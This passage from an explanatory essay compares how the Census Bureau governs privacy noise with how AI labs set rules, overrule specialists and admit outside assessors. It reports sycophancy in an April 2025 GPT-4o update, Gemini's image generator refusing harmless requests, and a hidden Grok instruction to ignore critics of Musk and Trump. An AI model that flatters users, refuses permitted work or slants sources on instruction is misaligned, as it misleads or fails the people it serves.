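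Congress told the White House budget office to write standards, with published risk assessments, for how sensitive each kind of government data is and how accessible it can safely be. The office had not issued the standards by July 2026, when the Data Foundation reviewed the order, so the department made its choice without the assessments Congress wanted.

Opponents of noise brought the lawsuits that reached court before the order. After Alabama dropped its case, America First Legal, a group co-founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force new 2020 census results. NPR reported in June 2026 that three judges had ruled that the challenge came too late. The group refiled, and its case against a different statistical technique continues. The order banned future use of noise, which opponents had not achieved in court.

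A later administration could revoke the order as quickly as this one issued it. But the next president takes office in January 2029, later than the Bureau had planned to finish designing and testing its system. Staff would then have to choose between a method they had prepared and one they had stopped developing.

### Who writes the rules at AI companies

An AI company's nearest equivalent to the Secretary of Commerce is its chief executive, who can also overrule the specialists but does not have to publish an order to do so.

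OpenAI's staff write its Model Spec, and members of the public can send comments. In 2025 the company also compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people from around the world and changed some passages. Decisions about dangerous abilities follow a more formal process, set out in the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

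The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and the company asked outside experts to comment on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" the final decision on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Google publishes a much shorter set of guidelines for its Gemini app. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects against the company's principles.

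OpenAI and Anthropic built their formal processes for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons. These processes are not used to decide whether an agent may tell an employer about someone's diagnosis. Handling personal facts is the part of an assistant's work most like a census, yet outsiders have a much harder time finding out who sets the rules for it than who sets epsilon, the privacy-loss parameter, at the Census Bureau.

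A board could review what shapes millions of an assistant's answers, such as training rules, the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, and the hidden instructions given to a model. It could not review the answers one by one, as the Disclosure Review Board reviews tables. The programmer's mistake in 2010 suggests that someone should also check the finished system, since a correct rule can produce biased results if an engineer applies it wrongly.

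In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic gives six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the assessors' reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

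These groups are known mainly for studying dangerous abilities, deception and the inner workings of models. Assessors looking for catastrophic risks have little reason to count how often a model refuses to answer a nurse's question, so they will see only one side of the tradeoff unless the agreed scope includes needless refusals as well as leaks. JASON's reviews were more useful here because they covered both privacy and the needs of data users.

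### Pressure on a lab's specialists

Commercial results can outweigh expert judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model because users had liked it in trials, although some of the company's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted it had made the wrong decision. Experts could be overruled in the same way on what an assistant should withhold, because users notice a refusal at once but may never learn of a leak.

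Public pressure can also correct specialists who have been too cautious. Early in 2024 a Google executive acknowledged that Gemini's image generator had become far more cautious than the company intended and refused harmless requests. Anthropic dropped Fable 5's hidden safeguard within days of the first criticism. In both cases people outside the company could see the problem or read about it.

Some changes never reach the specialists. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction for it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. Users caught the change because they could get Grok to show its instructions, so a company that keeps its instructions secret needs someone else to check for such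 changes.

Operators can also change the balance. Google lets businesses that build on Gemini loosen or tighten several of its safety filters, though not the protections for children. Two products built on the same model may therefore refuse and leak at very different rates. A lab's figures apply only to the settings it tested, so an operator that changes those settings should run the tests again.

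Lawsuits mostly push AI companies towards caution, because a family can sue over a dangerous answer, while a nurse who gets no answer rarely has a case worth bringing. A company that listened mainly to its lawyers would therefore withhold too much. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later the company announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, the change that users protested against that September. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change.

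Regulators can act faster than courts. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI gave people more information and more control over their data.

### Which safeguards held

The Disclosure Review Board protected the teenagers because it could stop a release that the survey's staff wanted. It had no such power over the Secretary, and neither did the 2025 principles. Two weeks after the order, the Bureau had marked the page on those principles as no longer current. DSEP had based its choice of method for 2030 on public discussion and a comparison of ten options, but a single signed order was enough to set that choice aside.

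A privacy protection lasts longer when a contract requires it. The Census Bureau combines its own records with states' unemployment insurance data to produce job statistics. About a dozen states had made noise infusion a condition of sharing their data, so the Bureau will keep using it in those products until the agreements change. A hospital could do something similar when it lets an AI agent read patients' records. If the contract set a maximum leak rate and required the hospital's consent to any weaker protection, a new chief executive at the AI company could not quietly relax the limit.

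The order cannot override any statute, and Cook told the August meeting that the Bureau's interpretation of Title 13 had not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that Title 13 also bars the use of people's census reports in court without their consent.

Conversations with an assistant have no equivalent protection. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, which the company would normally have erased within 30 days. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but for months OpenAI could not keep its promise to delete them, regardless of what its privacy specialists thought.

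A lab can't pass a law to protect its specialists' decisions, but it can make it harder to overrule them in secret. Its board could require a signed explanation, and test results for both leaks and failed tasks, before anyone overrules the specialists to loosen or tighten a rule. Emergencies need an exception, because a lab that discovers a serious leak should not wait for a meeting. The exception could expire after 30 days unless the board renewed it and published the reason.
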